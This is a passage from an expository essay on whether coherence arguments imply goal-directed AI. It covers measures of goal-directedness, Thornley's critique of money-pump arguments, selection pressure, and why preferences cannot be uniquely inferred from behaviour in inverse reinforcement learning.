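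"Best" might also mean shortest. A computer program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and pick the action that maximises Shah's function, but it would be much longer and predict no better.

The comparison comes out differently for a robot that reaches one particular square in a maze of 10,000 squares from any starting point. A table that gives one of four directions for each square takes 20,000 bits. Given a map of the maze, we could instead name the target square in 14 bits and add a route-finding program of perhaps a few thousand bits. There are only 10,000 such goals but 4¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, so a table filled in at random would almost certainly fit none of them. If we require the goal to be this simple, a great many possible behaviours would therefore refute the claim that the robot has one.

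The length of a program depends on the programming language. Fernandez notes that changing the language changes our results by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. For a simple system, though, the constant may be larger than the difference we are trying to measure.

Shah objected that the proposal applies too widely to support an argument about AI risk. For many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. This objection is stronger against the version based on effort, which depends on what the observer knows, than against the version based on length. Another commenter liked the definition but doubted its usefulness. To tell whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, they argued,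 we would have to work out its behaviour and compare it with what various maximisers would do, and by then we could probably check directly whether it would deceive us.

A preference for short explanations also counts against people who follow rules. If someone never lies, "she never lies" predicts her answers better than a calculation of what she hopes to achieve by each one, so her honesty would not count as goal-directed, even though honesty is a reasonable thing to care about. The VNM axioms also give no reason to expect utility functions to be simple. Fernandez expects that most systems more intelligent than humans will be best modelled as maximisers, but leaves the argument for another essay.

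Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, developed a version that a computer can estimate, in a project that Ngo mentored. They treat a reward function as simple if it is zero almost everywhere, which also creates the empty space that Wentworth's theorem needs. Their measure compares two ways of generating a policy:

G = P(policy | random sparse rewards) / P(policy | random actions).

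The numerator of G is the probability of getting a particular policy by drawing a few rewards at random and finding a policy that is optimal for them. The denominator is the probability of getting it by picking a random action in every state. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies, each equally likely under random actions. If random sparse rewards lead to a particular policy one time in 10,000, its G is about 105. *Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments*, an earlier write-up from the same fellowship, used rewards drawn uniformly, without requiring most of them to be zero.

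Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small worlds of this size, computed an optimal policy for half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. They then trained classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most informative clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifiers rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more states within reach, so an agent that always stays put would tend to get a low score. However, a low score is only evidence against goal-directedness, since some reward function may still fit the policy exactly. An agent that cares about every step could also get a low score while pursuing its goal perfectly.

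We can avoid searching through utility functions if we name one beforehand. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a measure for this case and illustrates it with a mouse that gets +1 for reaching some cheese and −1 otherwise. The measure uses policies that reach a given expected utility but are otherwise as random as possible. The mouse's score is how much better these policies predict its behaviour than guessing does. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can smell which. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores one bit per choice, because guessing is right only half the time. A mouse that always turns left scores zero. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it, since its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is. A score of zero would refute the claim that the mouse is pursuing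 or avoiding this cheese, but the mouse might still be pursuing something else.

### A table too large to exist

Physics might seem to impose a simplicity restriction by itself. Suppose a robot takes one of ten actions at each step and receives one of ten signals. After 40 steps there are 100⁴⁰ = 10⁸⁰ possible histories, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An arbitrary policy may prescribe an unrelated action for each history, and no look-up table could store that many actions. Ginsberg made a similar objection in *Universal Planning* to robots that would look up every situation in a table prepared in advance. The table's size generally grows exponentially with the complexity of the robot's surroundings.

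A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's theorem used description length to defend the idea that some goals are natural and others are not. We can restate a policy of following moral rules as a criterion for ranking histories of the universe, but he estimated that the criterion would take about 2 to the power 10⁸⁰ bits to write down. Changing the language wouldn't help, because any language in which the criterion was short would itself take about that many bits to define, and no physical system could use it.

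His opponent doubted the estimate. We can describe existing objects, even a rock drifting through space, as optimising some garbled function of the universe's history, and he didn't think specifying them would take nearly that many bits. If it did, he would conclude that our way of describing goals suits those objects badly, since they obviously exist.

Shah's construction supports the opponent. If an agent runs on a program of ordinary length, we can write its utility function as that program plus one line that assigns 1 to whatever action the program chooses and 0 to the rest. The table argument excludes almost every conceivable policy, but none that a real machine follows. A robot that cannot store a table must choose its actions some other way, but any robot can store a rule as short as "always twitch".

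## Do incoherent agents lose out, and by whose standard?

A machine can follow a rule as short as "always twitch", but we might still expect such machines to be rare. The usual reason for expecting coherence is that incoherent agents lose something. We can judge the loss by the agent's own preferences or by an outside measure, such as money, offspring or score in training.

The two standards can conflict, as an example in Grace's essay shows. A traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. She ends up with less money, and the airline might boast of having pumped her for it, but she isn't worried, because she wanted to see Paris for a bit and then come back. Incoherence can also be profitable. A worker who prefers job X to job Y, Y to Z and Z to X could grow rich by cycling through them if every employer paid new staff a bonus.

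Money pump arguments use the agent's own standard, since a strategy is dominated only if it is worse in some respect the agent cares about. Predictions about evolved animals and trained machines usually use an outside standard. Anyone who argues from one standard to the other has to show how they are connected.

### What would a coherence theorem have to prove?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the argument that uses the agent's own standard. Writers on AI risk often claim that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. They add that advanced AI won't pursue dominated strategies, and conclude that it will maximise expected utility. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that supports the first step.

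| Result | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The VNM theorem, and similar theorems by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey | We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if its preferences satisfy certain axioms | Dominated strategies don't come into it |
| Dutch book arguments | Bets can guarantee someone a loss exactly when their degrees of belief break the rules of probability | The result restricts beliefs, not preferences |
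| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms work like probabilities | It concerns neither preferences nor dominated strategies |
| The complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule out no possible circumstances | It assumes that preferences are already complete and transitive |

The complete class theorem comes closest, but it doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley thinks the mistaken claim probably began with a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that an agent whose preferences have no cycles must rank all its options.

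In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four VNM axioms. Thornley replies that money pumps aren't theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how agents choose. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they depend on whether his argument for completeness works. And Gustafsson was arguing about what rationality requires, while writers on AI want to predict what machines will do.

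One commenter called Thornley's title "just straightforwardly wrong". The cited results are theorems, and people call them coherence theorems, so the title is true only if a theorem must reach a conclusion about dominated strategies to count as a coherence theorem. The commenter also said that Thornley needed to make a stronger case against completeness and consider other ways of constructing betting arguments.

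### Never taking less than you turned down

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it always has to choose something. If it reliably takes one option, it prefers that option, but if it sometimes takes each, it may either be indifferent or have what he calls a preferential gap. We can tell the two apart by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may be just as undecided when we add a dollar to the egg.

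Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. She prefers A to A−, but has no preference between A and B or between B and A−. If she were indifferent in both cases, a utility function would need u(A) = u(B) and u(B) = u(A−), which contradicts u(A) > u(A−). Her preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function represents them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for this case in 1997. The woman can take A or go on, and if she goes on, she can take B or A−. She may go on because she doesn't prefer A to B, and may then take A− because she doesn't prefer B to A−. She then ends up with the egg and no dollar, although she could have had both and knew every option from the start.

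But her preferences don't force her to do this. Thornley suggests that she follow the rule of never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has turned down A, she can't take A−, so she takes B. She has no preference for A− over B, so the rule doesn't leave her worse off by her own standard.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it turns down X and is then offered Y and Z. It wouldn't have gone on if both were worse than X, so at least one of them isn't. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so both options would be worse than X, which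 we have ruled out.

Real agents often don't know what they will be offered later. If the woman gives up A to get the album and then finds that only the plain egg is left, the rule forbids her to take it. Thornley would blame this loss on her ignorance, not her preferences. That seems fair, since an expected utility maximiser with the same information could also have given up A and regretted it.

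Under the rule, her choices depend on her past. She may take either the plain egg or the album if she has never been offered anything else, but she has to take the album if she has already turned down the egg with a dollar. An onlooker who inferred her preferences from her choices would think they depended on her history, which would violate Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's axiom of memorylessness. Her preferences haven't changed, but she has to remember earlier offers to act on them safely.

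She also has to be careful about what counts as an option. Suppose she has a similar gap between an evening at the opera and an evening with friends, and doesn't mind which comes first. On Monday she can choose either. On Tuesday she can choose friends, or the opera plus a dollar. She goes to the opera on Monday and sees her friends on Tuesday. The reverse order would have given her the same two evenings and a dollar. Her choices still obey the rule when taken one evening at a time, because by Tuesday she has turned down only Monday with friends, and Tuesday with friends is no worse. To avoid the loss, she has to compare whole two-day plans.

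Thornley concludes that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced AI to have complete preferences. His argument is less effective against Yudkowsky's prediction about how agents will appear. The woman who turns down A and then takes B behaves exactly like someone with utilities u(B) = 3, u(A) = 2 and u(A−) = 1. Someone who saw only these two choices would have no evidence that her preferences were incomplete. They would need to know what she might have done on other occasions, such as whether she would sometimes take the plain egg over the album.

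### Would an incoherent agent reform itself?

Thornley's rule prevents losses without changing the agent's preferences. Grace had argued two years earlier that incoherent agents face some pressure to change their preferences. She thought Shah had shown only that coherence doesn't logically exclude any behaviour, and that it might still make some behaviour more likely.

Grace describes three ways this could happen. An agent may notice its inconsistent preferences and correct them. Its designers, or a process that selects for success, may make it more coherent. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She concentrates on the first and expects the other two to work similarly, though she hasn't thought them through.

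Her main example is a software assistant buying a gym membership for its owner. It offers $5 a week for an ordinary membership, then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes, and finally saves $1 by limiting use of the gym to evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. We could invent preferences that justify this, such as a fondness for agreeing to things. But if the assistant really wants its owner to have a good membership and keep their money, and merely weighs these aims differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standard and has a reason to change.

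Ngo objected that Grace hadn't explained what an agent's real preferences are, if not a summary of its behaviour. Grace offers an analogy with two parked cars, each containing a couple. One couple are happy to sit there. The other couple want to go to different places, and neither partner will let the other drive. The cars behave identically for now, but we expect the second one to move once the couple settle their argument. The analogy shows that internal conflict can matter without being visible. It helps less with a single machine, because it relies on our already knowing that each person in the car has preferences.

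Adam Shimi, who was also studying goal-directedness, hoped to answer Ngo's objection by restricting utility functions with assumptions about how minds work. Ngo doubted that this would be enough. He drew what he called a loose comparison with early AI researchers, whose main project was to translate concepts into mathematics and who failed badly at it.

Grace also has to explain why reform would make an agent more goal-directed, since coherence permits every kind of behaviour. She expects agents to end up much as they began, with fewer conflicts. A creature might trade red balls for blue ones at inconsistent rates, between ten and fifteen blue balls for each red one. After reform, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades, or something unrelated to balls. It will then waste fewer balls and pursue the same aims more forcefully. Similarly,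 a company that keeps switching between three chief executives with different plans wastes effort, even if none of them is trying to undermine the others.

Some agents that look odd from outside are under no pressure to change by their own standard. A creature that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days is coherent. But suppose it works for an owner who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball on any day, and it buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The owner now has a reason to change it. That reason comes from the owner's preferences, and would be just as strong if the owner disliked some other consistent taste.

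Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, so the pressure on them to be coherent can't have been very strong. She adds that it isn't even clear that an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent.

Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary for AI Impacts, the research group where she worked, lists what must be true before an incoherent agent will reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must then want to become coherent, though it might instead decide that losing money is good because each exchange that led to the loss was good. Finally, it must be able to change its own preferences.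 Grace warns that the pressure to become coherent may often be too weak to matter.

One reader of her essay thought that an agent that keeps losing money on one kind of trade might prefer to learn to refuse that trade and leave the rest of its preferences alone. It would then be under less pressure to reform them. Thornley's rule is a similar fix, but a much more general one.

Shah agreed with more of Grace's argument than she had expected. He had denied only that intelligence by itself implies goals. Grace proposed separating two steps: from no goals to weak goals, and from weak goals to strong ones. They agreed that coherence could produce some pressure at the second step, though neither knew how much. Shah thought the first step was one of the weaker points in the case for AI risk. He found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system wouldn't care about anything, and he questioned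 whether GPT-3, a language model of the time, cared about anything.

Part of the confusion came from the word "imply". Shah had originally written that coherence arguments do not "imply" goal-directed behaviour. Rob Bensinger, commenting under Grace's essay, pointed out that in ordinary speech "imply" often means "make more likely". He suggested "entail", which is now in Shah's title.

### Selection by an outside measure

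Selection can act on agents that have no preferences. *Agency and Coherence* describes an imaginary population of simple organisms that copy themselves and have random reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some of the organisms turn X into Y, Y into Z and Z back into X. Others reach a situation by a less reliable route than they could have taken. A few have reflexes that never undo each other's effects, so they more often reach the situation those reflexes lead to. If that situation helps them reproduce, they will have more descendants.

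Once coherent organisms are common, incoherent ones face more pressure to become coherent. Lifeless surroundings produce traps only by chance, but a coherent rival can seek out incoherent organisms and take their resources. *Agency and Coherence* therefore predicts that an AI trained alone will face less of this pressure than one trained among scheming competitors.

However, coherence may not be worth the extra time it takes. A commenter compared an agent that never makes a mistake and takes 1 unit of time per step with one that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units. If they race and a single mistake is enough to lose, the careless agent wins whenever it makes no mistakes. The probability of that is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 50.5%, over 68 steps and just below 50% over 69, so the careless agent is more likely to win any race of up to 68 steps. The commenter added that the calculation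 changes once the coherent agent can exploit its rival, but such an agent has to evolve first.

Whether an agent can be exploited also depends on who is trying to exploit it. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the character representing Wentworth claims that a system acts like an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it. The other speaker would say only that it is "agent-like with respect to you". An organism that its present neighbours can't exploit may still lose a great deal to a cleverer newcomer.

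In these stories, winning means having more offspring and resources. An organism whose reflexes consistently lead it somewhere useless is coherent, but selection will still remove it.

### Does training remove preferences for circular trajectories?

In a 2026 comment on Shah's essay, Yudkowsky argued that selection by an outside measure works against incoherence. If an AI learns by trial and error in almost any setting where later outcomes are scored, strategies that run in circles will score worse. He thinks something similar happened to animals, which in daily life mostly behave as if they had ranked their desires. One can always imagine an agent with an overwhelming preference for trajectories that contain circular trades, but Yudkowsky replied that training "would crush out infinite preferences over histories like that".

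Suppose training grades agents like the traveller by how much money they have at the end, and each flight costs $100. An agent that loves round trips to Paris finishes $200 behind one that stays at home, so training will tend to remove its love of round trips. But the agent was coherent, and it got a low grade because it cared about something other than money. If training had graded agents by the number of flights they took, it would have encouraged the round trips.

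Another commenter made a similar point by dividing the argument into two parts. First, we need some reason to think the agent cares about outcomes. Second, we infer that if it does, and is highly competent, it will do dangerous things, such as gathering power. On this reading, Shah's point was that the second part isn't enough by itself.

This commenter accepted that training could supply the first part, and agreed that developers already train AIs in a way that makes them care about outcomes. But that is a claim about what developers do and how training works, and the coherence theorems don't establish it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't show that agents care about outcomes either, because it assumes that only the final state has value.

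A third participant thought Shah's title was false because people use the phrase "coherence arguments" for a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's argument about training, and many of these do imply goal-directed behaviour. The second commenter wanted to reserve the phrase for the step from pursuing outcomes effectively to having consistent preferences. That disagreement is about terminology, but the second commenter also thought that the assumption about outcomes was the most important part of the case for AI risk and deserved much more of the discussion.

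They tested their views on an imaginary classroom stock market, where the pupils don't care how much pretend money they finish with but enjoy making prices match their favourite funny numbers. The second commenter expected the market to be full of easy profits that nobody bothers to take. The third replied that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to anyone who traded consistently. This is a good reply if some pupils do want money and the teacher doesn't hand out more. If every pupil prefers funny numbers, or the teacher hands out more money each morning, the incoherent prices can last.

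### Why evolution has not produced maximisers

Evolution has long selected animals by an outside measure, the number of surviving offspring, but it hasn't produced animals that try to maximise that number. In *Is strong coherence anti-natural?*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod takes this as a reason to doubt that intelligent systems tend to become maximisers with a single, fixed utility function. Mammals have fears, friendships and a love of play. These helped their ancestors to reproduce, but mammals now value them for their own sake, more strongly in some situations than in others. DragonGod expects training to produce a similar collection of changeable drives in machines.

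A common reply is that an advanced AI, unlike an animal, could redesign itself. It might notice that its drives interfere with each other and replace them with something closer to a utility function. Another commenter argued that even a small coherent part of an agent could gradually take over, because its pieces work together while the other parts interfere with one another. A reader suggested something similar about goal-directed parts in a comment on Shah's essay, and Shah replied that a proof would need some assumption about the rest of the machine.

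DragonGod thinks that an agent with changeable values wouldn't want to fix them permanently, because that would go against its current values. DragonGod wouldn't take a pill that turned its user into an expected utility maximiser. Critics pointed out that an agent could refuse the pill and still build a separate machine with fixed goals, as people might. One also asked whether anyone would take a pill that made them slightly less coherent. A person could reasonably refuse both pills, since either might change what they care about.

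## Can an agent's preferences be worked out from what it does?

Whether an agent loses by its own standard depends on what it really prefers, and Ngo thought Grace had never explained what it means to really prefer something. An observer can't work out an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone, even if he has settled every question about how to describe states and actions and knows what the agent would do in each state. He also needs to know something about what the agent believes and how well it acts on its preferences.

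### One set of bets, many beliefs

A bookmaker offers a woman a choice of two tickets. One pays $10 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays $10 if it stays dry. She is indifferent between them, and would be for any other prize. The obvious conclusion is that she gives rain a probability of 1/2. If $10 is worth 12 to her and nothing is worth 0, each ticket has an expected utility of 6:

1/2 × 12 = 1/2 × 12.

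But she might give rain a probability of only 1/3 and care more about money when it rains, perhaps because she will need a taxi. If $10 is worth 18 to her in the rain and 9 in dry weather, each ticket again has an expected utility of 6:

1/3 × 18 = 2/3 × 9.

No other bet on the weather would settle the matter. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Take any probabilities p and utilities u that fit the agent's choices, and replace each p(s) with some other probability q(s) above zero. Then multiply the utility of every prize in state s by p(s)/q(s). Since

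q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x) = p(s)u(x),

every bet keeps its expected utility, and the agent chooses exactly as before. Her choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state.

The VNM theorem avoids this problem because its lotteries come with known probabilities. Savage's theorem derives the probabilities from the agent's choices, but the answer is unique only if we assume state independence, meaning that a prize's value doesn't depend on the state in which the agent receives it. Baccelli points out that behaviour can't support this assumption, because the woman who gives rain a probability of 1/3 also satisfies all of Savage's axioms.

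We might adopt state independence anyway, as the simpler hypothesis, but the probabilities we infer would then depend on how we describe the prizes. Suppose that a crown will be worth one dollar if it rains and two dollars if it stays dry, and that the sums are small enough for twice as much money to be worth twice as much to her. One onlooker counts in dollars and sees that she wants one dollar in the rain to make up for one in dry weather. If he assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather, he concludes that she gives rain a probability of 1/2. Another onlooker counts in crowns and sees that she wants two crowns in the rain to make up for one in dry weather. If he assumes that a crown is always worth the same to her, he concludes that she thinks rain is half as likely as dry weather, and so gives it a probability of 1/3.

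The two accounts would predict different choices if she could influence the weather. Suppose she will have $10 tomorrow whatever happens. If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she has no reason to make rain more likely. If $10 is worth 18 to her in the rain and 9 otherwise, she would pay to make rain more likely. Many decision theorists believe that choices can reveal beliefs only in situations like this. Baccelli disagrees, arguing that the problem is less severe for some alternatives to expected utility theory, and that influence over events isn't always necessary. But if an agent maximises expected utility and can only bet, its choices still fit both accounts.

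David Lewis and Donald Davidson thought that an ideal interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a person could deduce what she believes and desires, using theorems that derive probabilities and utilities from preferences. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that no existing theorem makes this possible. Lewis and Davidson relied on the theorem from Jeffrey's theory, which has fairly undemanding conditions but doesn't fully determine a person's probabilities and utilities. Suppose that Karla considers two possibilities: that it snows in London and she has a successful career, and that it snows in Copenhagen and she has a successful career. Even an interpreter who knew every choice she was disposed to make might be unable to tell which she thought more likely.

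Savage's theorem leaves less ambiguity but requires too much of Karla, who must have preferences about acts that lead to the same consequence in every state. If she thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, she must be able to rank an act whose consequence is the same whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. A third approach adds separate facts about which things Karla believes more strongly. This removes the ambiguity, but the interpreter can't observe those facts, and they are part of what he was trying to find out.

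We can still predict choices. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) do not assume state independence. They have a machine learn a single function that scores whole acts, without dividing the score into beliefs and tastes. Their example is an employee who decides whether to refund a customer for a faulty product. A machine could learn to predict her decisions this way without learning whether she refuses refunds because she thinks customers are lying or because she doesn't care about them.

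### Any goal fits any behaviour

An agent may also be forgetful, impatient or bad at planning. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat everything that connects an agent's goals to its actions as a single object, the planner.

The argument starts with a Markov decision process that has no rewards. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state, and represents what the agent wants. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function, while other planners make mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the agent follows.

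Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that returns π whatever the reward function. Then p(R) = π, so R is compatible with the behaviour. Since R was arbitrary, the policy tells us nothing about the agent's goals unless we know something about its planner. (Ngo's objection about strange initial beliefs is a special case, because beliefs are part of the planner.)

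Suppose an office worker's colleagues sometimes bring in cake, which she eats, and sometimes fruit, which she refuses. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy. In her case, the three pairs are as follows.

| Planner | Eat cake | Refuse cake | Eat fruit | Refuse fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: eats cake and refuses fruit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
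| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

With the first pair, she wants nothing and acts out of habit. With the second, she always gets what she wants, and her reward function is the one Shah used to show that every policy maximises something. With the third, she does the worst possible thing every time. A friend might offer a fourth account, in which she dislikes fruit and would rather not eat cake, but can't resist cake when it is in front of her. This account gives her a reward of 1 for refusing either food and 0 for eating it, and a planner that works properly except when there is cake.

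The friend could defend this account by pointing out that she avoids the bakery on her way home and gives away any cake she receives as a present. But this only adds more states to the policy, and the greedy pair can fit them with a reward of 1 for avoiding the bakery and another for giving the cake away. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the onlooker knows the whole policy, so he would learn nothing more by watching her.

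An onlooker can also see mistakes where there are none. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational, because she may choose one today and the other tomorrow. Thornley's woman with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album could behave like this without making a mistake. This matters for language models, because developers often train them on people's choices between pairs of answers without letting those people record that two answers are incomparable.

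### How wrong could an assistant be?

Suppose we build an assistant to serve the office worker's interests, and it can't rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure its mistakes by regret. If V\*(R) is the most that any policy could achieve for the reward function R, and V(π, R) is what the assistant's policy π achieves, then

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R).

They cite an earlier result that for every policy π, there is some reward function R for which π's regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have for any reward function.

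A single choice shows where the half comes from. The assistant orders either cake or fruit for the office worker, and the value of each to her can be anything from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is 2, which occurs if it orders something worth −1 when the alternative was worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, because it orders the right food half the time. With any other odds, including always ordering cake, it is more likely to order one food than the other, and its expected regret is above 1 if that food is worth −1 to her and the other is worth 1. The lowest worst-case expected regret is therefore 1, which is half of 2.

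This is only a worst-case bound, so it doesn't imply that assistants will usually do this badly. An assistant with good reason to think that most people like cake could expect to do better, but that reason would have to come from something other than her behaviour.

### Why doesn't the simplest explanation win?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations doesn't help eliminate the three degenerate pairs, even though they look contrived. Such a preference usually does help scientists with a similar problem, when infinitely many theories fit their data.

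They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function of any compatible pair gives the policy. This takes only a short additional program, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But each degenerate pair also takes only a short additional program to construct from the policy. The indifferent pair combines the planner "return this policy" with a reward of zero, and the greedy pair combines the planner "take the action with the highest reward" with the reward "give 1 to whatever this policy does".

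Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy takes a million bits, and that each of these additional programs takes at most 100. Then every compatible pair takes at least 999,900 bits, and each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100. The degenerate pairs are therefore within 200 bits of the simplest compatible pair.

This remains true even if people really consist of a goal and an imperfect planner. In that case, the shortest program for someone's policy might store her true goal and simulate her true planner. The degenerate pairs could contain that program and use its output, so they would still be nearly as short as the true explanation.

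Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that the explanation we would consider reasonable is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify exactly how large each of a person's biases is. In experiments, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would need to say how much of each price was bias and how much was a real desire for the item. People also disagree about what is irrational. When researchers asked which of the Allais choices was rational, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the correct division into goals and mistakes depends on such judgements, it contains information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about length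 as a conjecture, since they have no exact definition of "reasonable".

Another part of their argument needs no such definition. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program. So even if the friend's account of the office worker were the simplest of all, an account that reversed both her goal and her way of pursuing it would be almost as simple.

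This also limits what we can conclude about the maze robot that always reaches one square. A program that assigns −1 to the square and searches for the lowest total is just as short as one that aims for the square. We say the robot wants to reach the square because we assume agents generally try to get what they want.

All these lengths depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the friend's account and every other explanation is enormously long, which would make the friend's account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as finding the highest number in a list or reversing a sign, have short programs. This seems fair, since anyone who designed a language around the friend's account would need to know beforehand that it was correct. But no definition of a reasonable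 language is generally accepted, so their theorem holds only for languages that meet their condition.

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as acting sensibly. They call these normative assumptions, because they can't come from observation alone. They hope that a few simple ones will let a machine infer the rest from data.

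### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, usually begins with an assumption about how the agent chooses its actions. Researchers may assume that the agent is optimal, or that it is "noisily rational", meaning that it chooses better actions more often than worse ones. Several ambiguities remain, but they are milder than those that arise without such an assumption.

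*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, divides the ambiguities in inferring preferences from behaviour into two kinds. "Representational" ambiguity is the harmless choice of scale that the VNM theorem also leaves open, and no experiment can remove it. "Experimental" ambiguity arises because we haven't seen the agent make choices that would reveal its preferences. For example, if it always goes to a nearby state x, we don't know how much it values a distant state y.

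We can resolve this by moving the rewards around. In Amin and Singh's example, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. Suppose it will collect only one of the two rewards and discounts rewards by 10% a step. If it prefers x at 10 steps to y at 4, then y must be worth between 0.9⁷ and 0.9⁶ times as much as x, or about 48% to 53%. An experimenter who can build any environment she likes needs few of these tests, because their number grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision she wants.

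Another ambiguity comes from rewards that cancel out over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the theorem that a single environment and a known discount factor β determine an agent's reward only up to a "potential", even when we know exactly how often it takes each action. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and replace the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) + β × (expected Φ of the next state) − Φ(s).

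The agent's behaviour doesn't change. Suppose β is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for being on a bus and 0 everywhere else. A commuter gets an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 for boarding and loses 10 for getting off. If she gets off one step later, the loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time she boards, so she gains nothing from an unnecessary trip. We therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether she enjoys boarding and hates getting off, or has no feelings about either.

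This ambiguity disappears if we watch her in the right variety of circumstances. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that observing a noisily rational agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover its reward up to a constant. If the commuter became less patient and her discount factor fell to 0.5, boarding would still be worth 9 but the later penalty for getting off would count as only 5. If the buses were so full that half her attempts to board failed, she would get 9 for each attempt but incur the penalty only half as often, for an average gain of 4.5. In either case she would start taking buses for fun, which a commuter with no feelings about buses would not do.

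*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for several agents with the same goal in different environments. In this setting, observing one agent in one environment is never enough to recover its reward completely, although it might be enough if the environment changed over time and the agent adapted. Predicting what the agents would do in a new environment takes less information than recovering their reward completely.

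Observing an agent in more environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an agent that maximises R and one that minimises −R will do the same thing in every environment. The results about buses and distant states avoid this by fixing the planner in advance, and they can go wrong if the agent's actual planner is different. A noisily rational person who wanted to avoid cake might occasionally eat some by accident. If the office worker eats it every time, an algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will infer that she wants it, even if her friend is right.

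### Working out beliefs from known goals

If we know an agent's utility function, we can learn a lot about its beliefs from its behaviour. Levine illustrates a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt with an agent that wants to cure a patient and must choose between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment can work. We set this variable to favour the first treatment with probability α and observe how the agent's choice changes as we vary α.

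Suppose that, in the cases where they can work, the agent expects the first treatment to cure a fraction a of patients and the second a fraction b. An optimal agent switches between them when

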